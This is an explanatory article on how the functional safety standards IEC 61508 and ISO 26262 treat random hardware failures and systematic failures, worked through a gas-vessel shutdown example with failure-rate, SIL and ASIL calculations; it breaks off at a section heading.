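# Random and systematic failures in functional safety standards, and how security was added

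## Functional safety and its two kinds of failure

Functional safety is the part of a system's overall safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, an instrument that shuts a valve when it detects rising pressure in a chemical reactor can fail to act, unlike a thick steel wall around the reactor, which protects people without having to do anything. Other systems that provide functional safety include airbag controllers, railway signalling and the emergency shutdown systems of refineries. Many of the industries that use these systems follow standards derived from IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

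Functional safety standards sort failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from parts that wear out or break, and engineers calculate a rate for them. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a software bug or an error in a specification. The standards require careful working methods for these instead of a calculated rate.

### A shutdown system

Suppose a pipe feeds gas into a vessel in a chemical plant, and the vessel can hold 20 bar. If the outlet blocks while the feed keeps running, the pressure climbs until the vessel bursts, which may kill anyone nearby. The overpressure is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. To guard against it, the plant's engineers fit a pressure sensor, a valve on the feed pipe, and a controller (a small industrial computer) that compares the sensor's reading with a limit of 12 bar. Electric power holds the valve open, and a spring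 shuts it when the controller cuts the power. Together, the three devices carry out one safety function, which is to close the feed valve when the pressure passes 12 bar. A safety function is an action that a system must perform to keep a hazard under control.

Without a performance requirement, nobody can tell whether a safety function has failed. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. Suppose the valve took 8 seconds to close when new and now takes 13. Lundteigen and Rausand would call this drift an error, meaning a deviation from the target that still meets the requirement. The closing function fails when the closing time first exceeds 15 seconds. A failure is therefore an event at a point in time, and it often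 goes unnoticed. In normal operation the valve stays open for months, and a slow valve looks the same as a good one until somebody tests it or the pressure rises and it has to close.

The word "fault" is more confusing because its definitions conflict. Lundteigen and Rausand define it as the state of a device after a failure. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the car industry's standard, reverses the order and defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. The second definition suits software better, since a bug can exist in a program for years before it causes a failure. Lundteigen and Rausand themselves use it when discussing design mistakes.

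Engineers who do not want to rely on one valve can fit two in the same pipe, so that either can stop the gas. This is redundancy. If each valve fails to close on one demand in a hundred, and the two fail independently, both fail on one demand in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). All of that improvement rests on the word "independently". ISO defines dependent failures as those for which the multiplication goes wrong:

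P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B)

The most important case is the common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several redundant channels at once. If a technician packs both valves with the wrong grease and both jam, the second valve provides no protection. Comparing two sensors has the same weakness. In ISO's example, a system compares two temperature sensors and moves to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift together, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the error.

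### IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 61508 applies to safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable devices carry out in any industry. IEC published the first edition in 1998. The second edition, which is still in force, replaced it on 30 April 2010, and its first part is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). *Standards Development*, a page from The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help to revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition.

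IEC 61508 is a "basic safety publication", which means that other committees are supposed to build on it. IEC says a major objective of the standard is for committees that know a particular industry to write their own standards within the general framework, and for engineers to use IEC 61508 directly where no such standard exists. The plant with the gas vessel would normally work to IEC 61511, the version for the process industries. Nuclear plants and factory machinery have their own versions. Protection against deliberate attack is mostly outside the framework, in separate security standards.

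ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the adaptation for road vehicles. The first edition, published in 2011, covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The second, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles, as well as guidance on semiconductors. A third is in preparation, and its Part 8 became a draft international standard in October 2026.

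Both standards grade how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 uses the safety integrity level, or SIL, a scale from 1 to 4 on which SIL 4 is the strictest and each step carries a numerical target for dangerous failures. The level belongs to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve, so people who speak of "a SIL 3 valve" are using shorthand. The draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), rules out a final SIL statement for part of a function. IEC does not prescribe a level for any particular function. The plant's analysts have to work out how likely and how harmful a burst vessel would be, and how much of that risk the shutdown system must remove.

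ISO 26262 defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. The ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements and safety measures a developer must apply. ISO does not count QM, the class below A, as an ASIL.

### Random hardware failures

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines the two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from one or more of the ways in which hardware can degrade. Ladkin (2018) reproduces the 2010 wording in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, and explains it as meaning "that your kit breaks." Ladkin warns that probability theorists and statisticians use "random" in a different sense.

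Parts of the shutdown system can fail even if the design is sound and the parts were good to begin with. A transistor in the sensor's electronics may break down, freezing the reading at 6 bar. The contacts of the controller's output relay may weld together, so that it can no longer cut the power to the valve. The valve's spring may snap from fatigue after years under tension.

A note to the definition explains why such failures occur at predictable rates but at unpredictable times. Equipment contains many components, each of which degrades through several mechanisms at different speeds, and manufacturing tolerances spread the failures out further. An operator with 500 identical sensors may expect about five to fail in the coming year, and can keep spares for them, without knowing which five.

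### Systematic failures

A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documents or similar factors can eliminate it. The notes to this definition list causes such as human error in the safety requirements specification, in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of hardware, and in the design or implementation of software.

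The controller's program may contain a bug that makes it stop reading the sensor if an operator acknowledges two alarms within the same second. The plant may run for ten years before anybody does that, and the bug would cause harm only if the pressure then rose before somebody restarted the controller. The mistake may also be in the specification. Suppose the engineers required the valve to close within 15 seconds, but with the outlet blocked the pressure rises from 12 bar to the bursting point in 9 seconds. The vessel would burst even though every device worked as specified, so testing against the specification would not uncover the mistake. A third example, from Lundteigen and Rausand's list of installation failures, is a fitter mounting the valve in the wrong direction.

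The difference between the two kinds is clearest in repair. Replacing a snapped spring restores the valve, but a new controller of the same model, loaded with the same program, has the same bug. IEC states in its notes that corrective maintenance without modification will usually leave the cause in place, and that a person can bring on a systematic failure by simulating its cause. Anyone who knows about the two alarms can therefore stop the controller whenever they like.

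A redundant controller protects well against a welded relay, because the two relays are unlikely to weld in the same week, but it does not protect against the bug if it runs the same program and receives the same alarms. More generally, Lundteigen and Rausand write that a systematic fault copied into several channels produces a common-cause failure when the triggering conditions are similar.

Lundteigen and Rausand also set out the sequence of events, adapting a diagram from ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability calculations for safety systems. First, somebody makes a mistake at some stage of the system's life, leaving a fault that often goes undiscovered. The system fails only when a condition arises that triggers the fault, and it keeps failing in that condition until somebody corrects the fault. "Deterministic" therefore describes the link between trigger and failure, though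 the trigger itself may be unpredictable. Lundteigen and Rausand accept that where triggers arrive at random, one can argue that the failures do too.

Some failures are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. Suppose the valve's spring snaps because the gas contains hydrogen sulphide and the designer chose a steel that cannot withstand it. The spring has degraded physically, as in a random hardware failure, but other springs of that steel will fail the same way until the design changes. The PDS method, a Norwegian scheme for reliability calculations, classes breakages from stresses beyond the design limits, such as unforeseen sand in the flow, as systematic. Human slips are harder still to classify. IEC 61508 has only the two categories, so when a tired technician forgets to reopen the sensor's connection after a test, the failure is systematic. ISO/TR 12489 has a class of random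 human failures, which includes routine omissions. Sorting the same plant maintenance records by each scheme will therefore give different totals.

### Why the standards separate them

Older shutdown systems did their logic with relays and hard wiring. These devices fail mostly by wearing out, and an industry that has installed thousands of them can count the failures. In the 1980s, programmable electronics began to take over this work in industrial plants, so part of the protection now consisted of software. Software does not wear out, but a bug is present in every copy from the first day until somebody finds it and corrects the program. Failure counts from one program are also weak evidence about the next, which has different code and different bugs. The trend has continued, and in the introduction to its 2025 draft, IEC describes computer-based systems as increasingly taking on safety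 functions in all sectors.

exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a short paper from a company that certifies safety equipment, recounts how the standards committee handled this. The members were discussing which types of failure the probability calculation should include. They decided to count random failures and to leave systematic ones out, on the reasoning that a change to the design or the procedure would remove a systematic failure for good, so that it would never occur again. exida considers this too optimistic, because fixes do not always work.

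The notes to the IEC definitions give a different reason. According to the notes, engineers can predict failure rates from random hardware failures "with reasonable accuracy", but systematic failures are hard to quantify statistically because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. By this reasoning, systematic failures might well need a number, but nobody knows how to get it. exida's reason, that a systematic failure disappears once somebody fixes it, covers only bugs that have already been found. Undiscovered bugs, such as the double-alarm bug before anyone has hit it, are more dangerous, and only the reason in the notes applies to them.

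Engineers treat the two kinds of failure differently. For random failures, such as those of the transistor, the relay and the spring, they look up or measure failure rates, combine them, and compare the result with the target for the required SIL. For systematic failures, such as the bug, the wrong closing time and the backwards valve, they follow prescribed practices of specification, review, testing and documentation. These practices become stricter as the SIL rises, and IEC grades them on a separate scale called systematic capability. Rajaram (2020), writing for Texas Instruments, explains that chip makers work the same way under both standards, managing systematic failures through rigorous development and excluding them from the hardware calculation. IEC concedes in the draft that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a developer who has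 met all the requirements to claim that the safety function achieves its numerical target. The claim therefore covers the whole function, including its software, although the calculation covers only the hardware.

Developers often make such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the shutdown system, the safety case would contain the failure calculation for the sensor, controller and valve, the records of how people specified, programmed, installed and tested them, and an argument that the calculation and records together show the system is safe enough for this vessel in this plant.

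## How random hardware failures become a number

The calculation for the gas vessel's shutdown system starts with the parts inside the sensor, controller and valve, such as resistors, chips, relays and springs. Engineers give each part a failure rate, λ (lambda), the number of failures they expect per hour of operation. The rates are so small that engineers count them in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. A rate of 50 FIT is an average of one failure per 20 million hours, or about 2,300 years. A plant with 2,300 such parts in service will therefore have about one failure a year, though nobody expects any single part to last 2,300 years.

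### Where the rates come from

Part 5 of ISO 26262, which covers hardware, allows three sources of failure rates (ISO, 2018). Developers can take them from a recognised handbook, such as SN 29500 or the US military's MIL-HDBK-217. They can calculate them from field returns (failed parts that come back from customers), with a confidence level of at least 70%. Or they can use expert judgement, provided they set the criteria before estimating.

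The confidence level determines how many operating hours are needed to support a low failure rate. Suppose a sensor model has run for H hours in total, across all its users, without a dangerous failure. If the true rate were λ, the probability of no dangerous failures in that time would be e^(−λH). Setting this probability to 30% gives the upper limit at 70% confidence, λ = 1.2/H. Supporting a rate of 200 FIT therefore takes 6 million hours without a dangerous failure, which 500 sensors running continuously accumulate in under a year and a half. Supporting 10 FIT takes 120 million hours.

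A failure rate also depends on conditions of use. The chipmaker Texas Instruments lists the assumptions behind its figures, including the chip's temperature and power, the pattern of use over its life, and the flux of neutrons from cosmic rays, which can flip bits in memory. It uses the neutron flux at sea level in New York City, so its figures understate the failure rate for a car in the mountains. Texas Instruments also assumes that half of the transient faults in memory and digital logic are harmless.

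Most calculations then treat λ as constant over time. The probability that a part has failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt when λt is small

A constant failure rate means that a ten-year-old part that still works is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This is a fair approximation for the middle of a part's life, but not for new parts with manufacturing defects or old parts that are wearing out. It therefore works if the plant removes defective parts early and replaces the rest before they wear out.

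### Dangerous and undetected failures

Only some failures stop the feed valve from closing. If the controller loses power, the spring shuts the valve, which interrupts some production but protects the vessel. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, calls this a safe failure, and calls a failure dangerous if it can leave the system unable to act. Rausand also divides failures by whether the system's own diagnostics or normal operation reveal them. A diagnostic may check one circuit's voltage or timing against known limits, or compare the data in two units and report a difference.

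Analysts do the sorting in a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). They list the ways each part can fail, share the part's rate among them, and record for each one whether it is dangerous and whether a diagnostic would find it. For the shutdown system, the totals might look like this, in FIT:

| Device | Safe | Dangerous, detected | Dangerous, undetected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
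| Sensor | 250 | 300 | 50 | 600 |
| Controller | 500 | 480 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Valve | 270 | 0 | 130 | 400 |
| Whole channel | 1,020 | 780 | 200 | 2,000 |

The channel's rate is the sum of the three devices' rates because the channel works only if all three do. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that diagnostics detect, here 780/980, or about 80%. The valve has no coverage, since no electronic check can show whether a valve that has stood open for months would still close.

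Detected failures contribute little to the result, provided somebody repairs them quickly. If each repair takes eight hours, they put the channel out of action for about 6 millionths of the time (780 × 10⁻⁹ × 8). The 200 FIT of dangerous undetected failures contribute far more, because they remain until somebody looks for them.

### Proof tests and the single channel

The way to look for them is a proof test, in which technicians exercise the whole function, for example by feeding the sensor a false high pressure and watching whether the valve closes. Suppose they do this once a year, so that the test interval T is 8,760 hours, and that each test finds every fault. Just after a test, the probability that the channel has an undetected dangerous fault is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to λT just before the next test. A demand, meaning a real rise in pressure, can come at any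 point in the year, so the relevant figure is the average:

PFDavg = λT/2 = (200 × 10⁻⁹ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁴

PFDavg is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand. In this example, the shutdown system would fail on about one demand in 1,100. If the outlet blocks once in ten years, the vessel would burst about once in 11,000 years.

IEC 61508 compares this figure with the bands for its safety integrity levels. Functions that face a demand more than once a year, or that work continuously, have a different measure called PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give the bands as follows:

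| Level | PFDavg | PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The single channel falls in the SIL 3 band, but only just, and the test schedule matters as much as the hardware. With a test every two years, the same devices give 1.8 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 band. An imperfect test has a similar effect. If the yearly test finds only 90% of the faults and the rest remain until an overhaul after ten years, the average becomes

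0.9 × λT/2 + 0.1 × λ(10T)/2 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻³

so the 10% that the test misses contributes more than the 90% that it finds. The measure matters too. If the process needed the function continuously, a dangerous failure would lead straight to an accident and a yearly test would come too late. The PFH would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, again in the SIL 2 band.

### Two channels and common causes

The plant could install a second sensor, controller and valve, so that either channel can stop the gas. If the channels failed independently, both would be down at time t with probability (λt)². The average of this over the year is (λT)²/3, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. (Squaring the single-channel average would give a quarter instead of a third. That is too low, because technicians test both channels on the same day and the two probabilities then rise together.)

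This figure is nearly 900 times better than one channel, and it is too good to believe. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, in which a fixed share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both channels at once. With β = 5%, the formula becomes

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2
≈ 0.09 × 10⁻⁵ + 4.38 × 10⁻⁵
≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁵

The result is in the SIL 4 band, but about 98% of it is the common-cause term. The second channel improves the system by a factor of about 20, which is 1/β, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of β. If β were 2%, the result would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and if β were above about 11%, the system would no longer be in the SIL 4 band. A third identical channel would hardly help if the same causes disabled all three.

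Analysts have to estimate β for each plant because no handbook lists it. In IEC's (2025) draft of Part 6, the guidelines for applying the standard, analysts score a design using separate tables for logic units and for sensors and valves, then convert the scores into β. The draft also has new methods for circuit boards and complex chips. The third edition of Part 2, on which IEC closed voting in November 2026, adds requirements for common-cause analysis. Scoring tables make two analysts more likely to agree on a value such as 5%, but they cannot establish that the value is right for a particular plant's gas, valves and maintenance crew.

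IEC also limits what anyone can claim from such a formula. The lowest target for a single safety-related system is 10⁻⁵ on demand, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which IEC considers the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. The figure of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for independent channels is a tenth of the on-demand limit.

### Why the band does not earn the SIL

A calculated value in the SIL 3 band does not make the single channel a SIL 3 function. IEC sets a separate limit based on architecture, which depends on two properties of each subsystem. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of hardware faults that the subsystem can have and still work, so it is 0 for one channel and 1 for two channels of which either is enough. The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected:

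SFF = (λ_safe + λ_dangerous detected)/λ_total

The sensor has a safe failure fraction of 92%, the controller 98% and the valve 68%. In the tables that Rausand reproduces, complex devices with fractions between 90% and 99% can support at most SIL 2 without redundancy, and at most SIL 3 with a fault tolerance of 1. Simple devices with fractions between 60% and 90%, such as the valve, have the same limits. The single channel is therefore limited to SIL 2, although its PFDavg is in the SIL 3 band, and the double channel is limited to SIL 3.

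These limits prevent a developer from reaching a high SIL with one device and a very optimistic failure rate. Oddly, if the valve closed by mistake so much more often that its safe failures rose from 270 to 1,200 FIT, its safe failure fraction would pass 90% and it could support SIL 3 on its own, even though it would be no better at closing when the pressure rises.

Lundteigen and Rausand divide a SIL requirement into hardware, software and systematic parts, and a developer has to satisfy all three at the required level. The failure calculation and the architecture limits apply only to the hardware part.

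### The three metrics in ISO 26262

Car makers start from a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the steering must not lock while the car is moving", and sort hardware faults by how each could violate it. A single-point fault violates the goal by itself, in a part that has no safety mechanism. A residual fault also violates the goal by itself, in a part that has a safety mechanism, but the mechanism does not cover that fault. A latent fault does harm only in combination with another fault, and neither the safety mechanisms nor the driver detects it. The chipmaker Renesas gives the example of a failed clock monitor, which does no harm until the clock also malfunctions.

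The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate that remains after removing single-point and residual faults:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_single-point + λ_residual)/Σλ

The latent-fault metric (LFM) applies the same idea to the faults that are left:

LFM = 1 − Σλ_latent/Σ(λ − λ_single-point − λ_residual)

Finally, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average probability per hour, over the operating life of the system, that random hardware failures violate the safety goal. The targets in Part 5 are:

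| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | ≥ 90% | ≥ 97% | ≥ 99% |
| LFM | ≥ 60% | ≥ 80% | ≥ 90% |
| PMHF | < 100 FIT | < 100 FIT | < 10 FIT |

ISO (2018) sets no targets for ASIL A. It only recommends all the ASIL B targets and the latent-fault target for ASIL C. Developers may instead derive targets from a similar design that they already trust. ISO opened the ballot on a draft third edition of Part 5 on 14 October 2026, so the 2018 figures still apply.

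Suppose the electronics of a power steering system have a total failure rate of 500 FIT, all of it able to violate the safety goal, and safety mechanisms catch 99%. That leaves 5 FIT of residual faults, half the ASIL D limit of 10, and the SPFM is exactly 99%. At 98% coverage, 10 FIT would remain and the design would miss both targets. A design can also meet one target and miss the other. With 2,000 FIT and 99% coverage, it meets the SPFM target but leaves 20 FIT. With 50 FIT and 90% coverage, it leaves only 5 FIT but misses the SPFM target. Because SPFM is a ratio, it stays the same if a handbook overstates every rate by the same factor. ISO lists robustness against uncertain failure rates among the purposes of the two ratio metrics.

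Latent faults need their own target because they barely affect PMHF. Suppose a clock and its monitor each fail at 10 FIT, and nothing checks the monitor during 10,000 hours of driving. The λT/2 formula gives an average probability of 0.005% that the monitor has already failed, so the pair adds only about 0.0005 FIT to PMHF.

The 99% coverage figure itself needs support. In the first edition of Part 5, ISO (2011) did not count a fault as covered if the test interval plus the reaction time is longer than the time the vehicle can tolerate the fault. If a steering fault becomes dangerous within 50 milliseconds, a check every 100 milliseconds does not cover it, however reliably the check finds the fault.

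Instead of using PMHF, developers can examine each hardware part separately, which can give a different result. If the 500 FIT came from one large chip, this method would require 99.99% coverage for ASIL D, but 99% would be enough if it came from 100 parts of 5 FIT each.

Analysts often do these calculations in spreadsheets. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on tools for safety cases, demonstrates software that recalculates the SPFM whenever the spreadsheet changes and warns the user if the design misses its target.

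When several systems, up to ten, could each violate the same ASIL D safety goal, ISO lets a developer apply the 10 FIT limit to each system separately. The total for that goal can then approach 100 FIT.

### Predicted rates and field experience

ISO's notes on handbook data say that users generally consider the values conservative, meaning higher than the failure rates parts show in service. The PMHF limits are consistent with handbook data, so a developer who uses field statistics instead can adapt the limits to keep the target from becoming easier to meet. For example, the same steering unit might come to 12 FIT using handbook data and 3 FIT using field returns, with no difference in its actual safety. The notes do not say how large the difference between handbook and field rates usually is, so they do not provide a correction factor.

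Failure rates calculated from field data can instead be too low. Lundteigen and Rausand describe manufacturers building their databases from reported failures, warranty claims and returned products. If a plant scraps a jammed valve and buys another from stock, the failure never enters the database.

ISO warns that the calculated PMHF "can vary significantly" because the failure rates, failure modes and coverage are uncertain. It also says that the targets have no "absolute significance" but are useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. On this reading, a score of 5 FIT is good evidence that a design is better than one that scores 20 FIT by the same method, but weak evidence that a million cars driven for a thousand hours each will have five such failures.

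Operators can check a prediction against their own experience. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the claimed SIL, based on analysis and tests before installation, from the achieved SIL, based on operating records. With 500 valves at 130 FIT, yearly proof tests should find about one dangerous fault every two years. If they find six in one year, the valve's rate is probably nearer 1,300 FIT. The single channel's PFDavg would then be about 6 × 10⁻³, well inside the SIL 2 band.

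### Assumptions behind the number

Every figure above assumes a constant failure rate. Rausand counts ageing among the causes of random hardware failure, but the formula λT/2 does not account for it. If the plant keeps its valves past their useful life and the channel's failure rate triples, PFDavg also triples, but the calculation on file still gives the original value.

The calculation also requires analysts to know how the parts can fail. A failure mode missing from the FMEDA has no rate, and analysts can overstate the coverage of the modes they list. Identifying failure modes and estimating their coverage is manageable for a relay but harder for a large processor. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a control unit that uses only 3 FIT of an ASIL D budget. It warns, however, that automated driving needs far more powerful hardware,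 for which many of the standard's detailed analyses become very burdensome or impossible.

For redundant systems, analysts must estimate β, which represents how strongly the channels depend on each other. In the two-channel example, this estimate accounted for 98% of the result. It came from a scoring table or from judgement, because few plants see enough double failures to measure β.

The last assumption is that a channel is no more likely to fail when its failure would cause harm. This is so natural for hardware that the formulas leave it unstated. Corrosion is no more likely to seize the valve when the outlet is blocked, so an engineer can multiply the probability of a blocked outlet by the probability of a failed channel. An attacker can break this assumption by disabling the valve and blocking the outlet on the same day. Some ordinary causes break it too. If the solid deposits that block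 the outlet also jam the feed valve, the demand and the failure occur together, and the vessel will burst more often than once in 11,000 years.

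## How systematic failures are handled by rigour of process

IEC concedes in the introduction to its 2025 draft that nobody can in general quantify systematic failures, yet a developer who has met all the requirements may still claim the numerical target. In effect, prescribed working practices replace the calculation.

The shutdown system shows how much depends on this substitution. With one channel, its hardware fails on about 8.8 demands in 10,000, and SIL 2 allows up to 100. Mistakes in the software, the specification and the maintenance may therefore cause failures on about one demand in 110 before the function misses SIL 2. If the plant needs SIL 3 and installs the second channel, with the same program in both controllers, the hardware fails on 0.45 demands in 10,000 and the limit is 10. The allowance for mistakes then shrinks to about one demand in 1,050. Nobody calculates whether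 the program stays within either allowance. Instead, the developer follows the practices for SIL 2 or SIL 3, and an assessor confirms that they have done so.

The claim is true only if the developer met the requirements and software developed that way fails rarely enough. An assessor can check compliance by reading records and repeating some of the checks. IEC's support for the link between compliance and failure rate is "experience and judgement from practical experience gained in industry".

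### The safety lifecycle and its assessors

IEC organises the work as a safety lifecycle, a sequence of phases from the first concept of a plant to its decommissioning. Analysts identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them and allocate these to particular systems. Engineers then specify, build, install and validate those systems, and the operator maintains and modifies them. Software has its own lifecycle within the building phase, from requirements through architecture and code to testing. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), the 61508 Association's guide for assessors, requires every phase of the software lifecycle to have a defined scope, inputs and outputs.

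Different phases catch different mistakes. The engineers who gave the valve 15 seconds to close should have found their error during hazard analysis, by working out how long the pressure takes to burst the vessel. Commissioning tests should expose a valve that a fitter has mounted backwards. The software lifecycle covers both the double-alarm bug and its correction. Before changing the program, developers have to analyse which modules the change affects, and afterwards they have to verify those modules again. At SIL 3, the IEC also highly recommends revalidating the complete system.

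Someone other than the developers must also assess the work, and the assessor must be more independent at higher SILs. An independent person is enough at SIL 1. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or a separate organisation, and SIL 4 a separate organisation. Where there is a choice, the more independent assessor is preferable if the design is novel or complex, or if the team has no experience of similar designs. A large company can use its own staff as the separate organisation if they have separate management and resources.

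### The tables of techniques

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, contains tables of techniques for each phase, with a grade for each SIL. IEC (1997) explained the grades in a draft of the first edition:

- HR, highly recommended: a developer who leaves the technique out should explain why and agree the reason with the assessor.
- R, recommended: a weaker recommendation than HR.
- A dash: no recommendation either way.
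- NR, not recommended: a developer who uses the technique should explain why.

In that draft, for example, IEC did not recommend letting software reconfigure itself while running at SIL 2 or above.

"Highly recommended" is therefore close to compulsory, but a developer can justify not using the technique. Letters after a technique's number mark alternatives, of which the developer needs only one. IEC also wrote that it could not give an algorithm for combining techniques that would be correct for every application. Two teams can choose different sets of techniques for the same SIL and both comply.

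The same technique can also be applied with more or less rigour. An annex to the 2010 edition distinguishes three levels of rigour, which the 61508 Association reproduces. R1 is testing based on the tester's judgement, R2 is testing against an objective criterion, such as a measured share of the code, and R3 is systematic reasoning that a property holds, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4.

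### One module at SIL 2 and SIL 3

The controller's program has a module that reads the pressure sensor, compares the reading with 12 bar and cuts the power to the valve. At SIL 2 its developer already has a long list of highly recommended techniques, including structured design, a coding standard, analysis of how control and data flow through the code, and tests at the edges of the input range (just below and just above 12 bar). Parasoft's *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation*, from a company that sells testing tools, reproduces many of the 2010 grades. These are some that bear on the module:

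| Technique | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing system safety requirements into the software requirements | R | HR |
| Restricted subset of the programming language | – | HR |
| Fault detection in the software | R | HR |
| Defensive programming | R | HR |
| Formal inspections | R | HR |
| Tests that run every statement | HR | HR |
| Tests that take every branch | R | HR |
| Tests of the module's interfaces | R | HR |
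| Formal verification | – | R |

Practice can be stricter than the grades. The 61508 Association, for one, expects a safer subset of languages such as C at every SIL.

For example, suppose the module skips its reading while a flag shows that the controller is handling an alarm. In the double-alarm bug, one alarm sets the flag and then clears it, but two in the same second leave it set for good. A single test with high pressure and the flag clear could run every statement in the module, which would satisfy the SIL 2 coverage criterion. Taking every branch requires another test with the flag set. The tester sets it by hand, sees the module skip a reading, clears it, sees the module resume, and passes the code. The tests miss the bug because it is in the alarm code, which fails to clear the flag.

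Other SIL 3 techniques are more likely to help. The 61508 Association looks for a design tool that can verify the design, for example by checking a model of it for race hazards, which are faults that depend on the timing or order of events. The double-alarm bug is a race hazard, so the tool could find it if the model includes the alarm code. Defensive programming would not remove the bug, but it would limit the harm. If the module cuts the power whenever it has gone a second without a fresh reading, the two alarms cause the valve to shut and the plant loses some production.

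Where safety and non-safety functions share a controller, IEC requires developers to treat all the software as safety-related unless they can show that the functions are independent. This rule applies at every SIL and may matter more here than any of the additions. The alarm display is not part of the shutdown function but can stop it through the flag. A developer who followed the rule would have had to find that connection or develop the alarm code as carefully as the rest.

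### Systematic capability and the N + 1 rule

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, so a company that sells controllers claims a systematic capability for them instead, from SC 1 to SC 4. This grade is a measure of confidence that the product was developed rigorously enough for a function of the corresponding SIL. An SC 3 controller is suitable for a SIL 3 function, with respect to systematic faults, if the buyer follows its safety manual. The manual specifies the exact version and configuration, the assumptions behind the claim, the outstanding issues and the constraints on use. Existing software can qualify if its makers followed the standard, if it has a good enough operating history, or if somebody assesses it thoroughly afterwards.

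If an element's systematic capability is below the SIL of the function, the designer has to combine it with others. According to the chipmaker Microchip, the 2010 edition lets two sufficiently independent elements of SC N count together as at most SC N + 1. Designers may use an element in this way only once, so four SC 2 controllers do not make an SC 4 system. To count as independent, the elements must achieve the same result in different ways, use different types of equipment, and share no maintenance or test procedure and no power supply or other service whose failure would disable both.

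If the two-channel shutdown system uses two SC 2 controllers of the same model with the same program, it can support only SIL 2, although its hardware calculation fell in the SIL 4 band and the architecture limits allowed SIL 3. Two SC 2 controllers from different makers, with different programs, could count as SC 3, but they would still fail together if both makers worked from the same wrong closing time.

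Multiplying the failure probabilities of two fully independent SIL 2 channels would gain at least two SIL steps, but the IEC rule cautiously allows only one. This caution matters because the rule is easy to oversimplify. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, recalled being told that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508, and called such a general statement dangerous. A British defence standard then allowed combinations under strict conditions, but IEC 61508 did not.

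### Methods and decomposition in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 has similar tables, with the ASIL in place of the SIL. A double plus marks a highly recommended method, a single plus a recommended one, and an "o" no recommendation. ISO has no grade for "not recommended". The two standards agree closely at the top of their scales. The most demanding of the usual coverage criteria requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. IEC highly recommends it only at SIL 4, and ISO only at ASIL D. IEC highly recommends tests that take every branch from SIL 3 up, and ISO from ASIL B up.

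For redundancy, IEC starts from the elements and works out what they are worth together. ISO starts from a requirement and lets the developer split it into redundant requirements on independent elements, which is called ASIL decomposition. Microchip lists the permitted splits:

| Original | Possible splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
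| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets records the original level, and QM means ordinary quality management. If A to D count as 1 to 4 and QM as 0, every split adds up to the original. The steering system's ASIL D goal could become an ASIL B requirement on the main controller and another on an independent monitor that cuts the motor's power. This lowers the level by two, whereas IEC's rule lowers it by one, and ISO also allows developers to decompose more than once. The two scales do not correspond exactly, so this does not prove that ISO is more lenient. Decomposition also does not relax the targets for random hardware failures, so the steering system as a whole still has to meet its 10 FIT limit.

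### The evidence that rigour works

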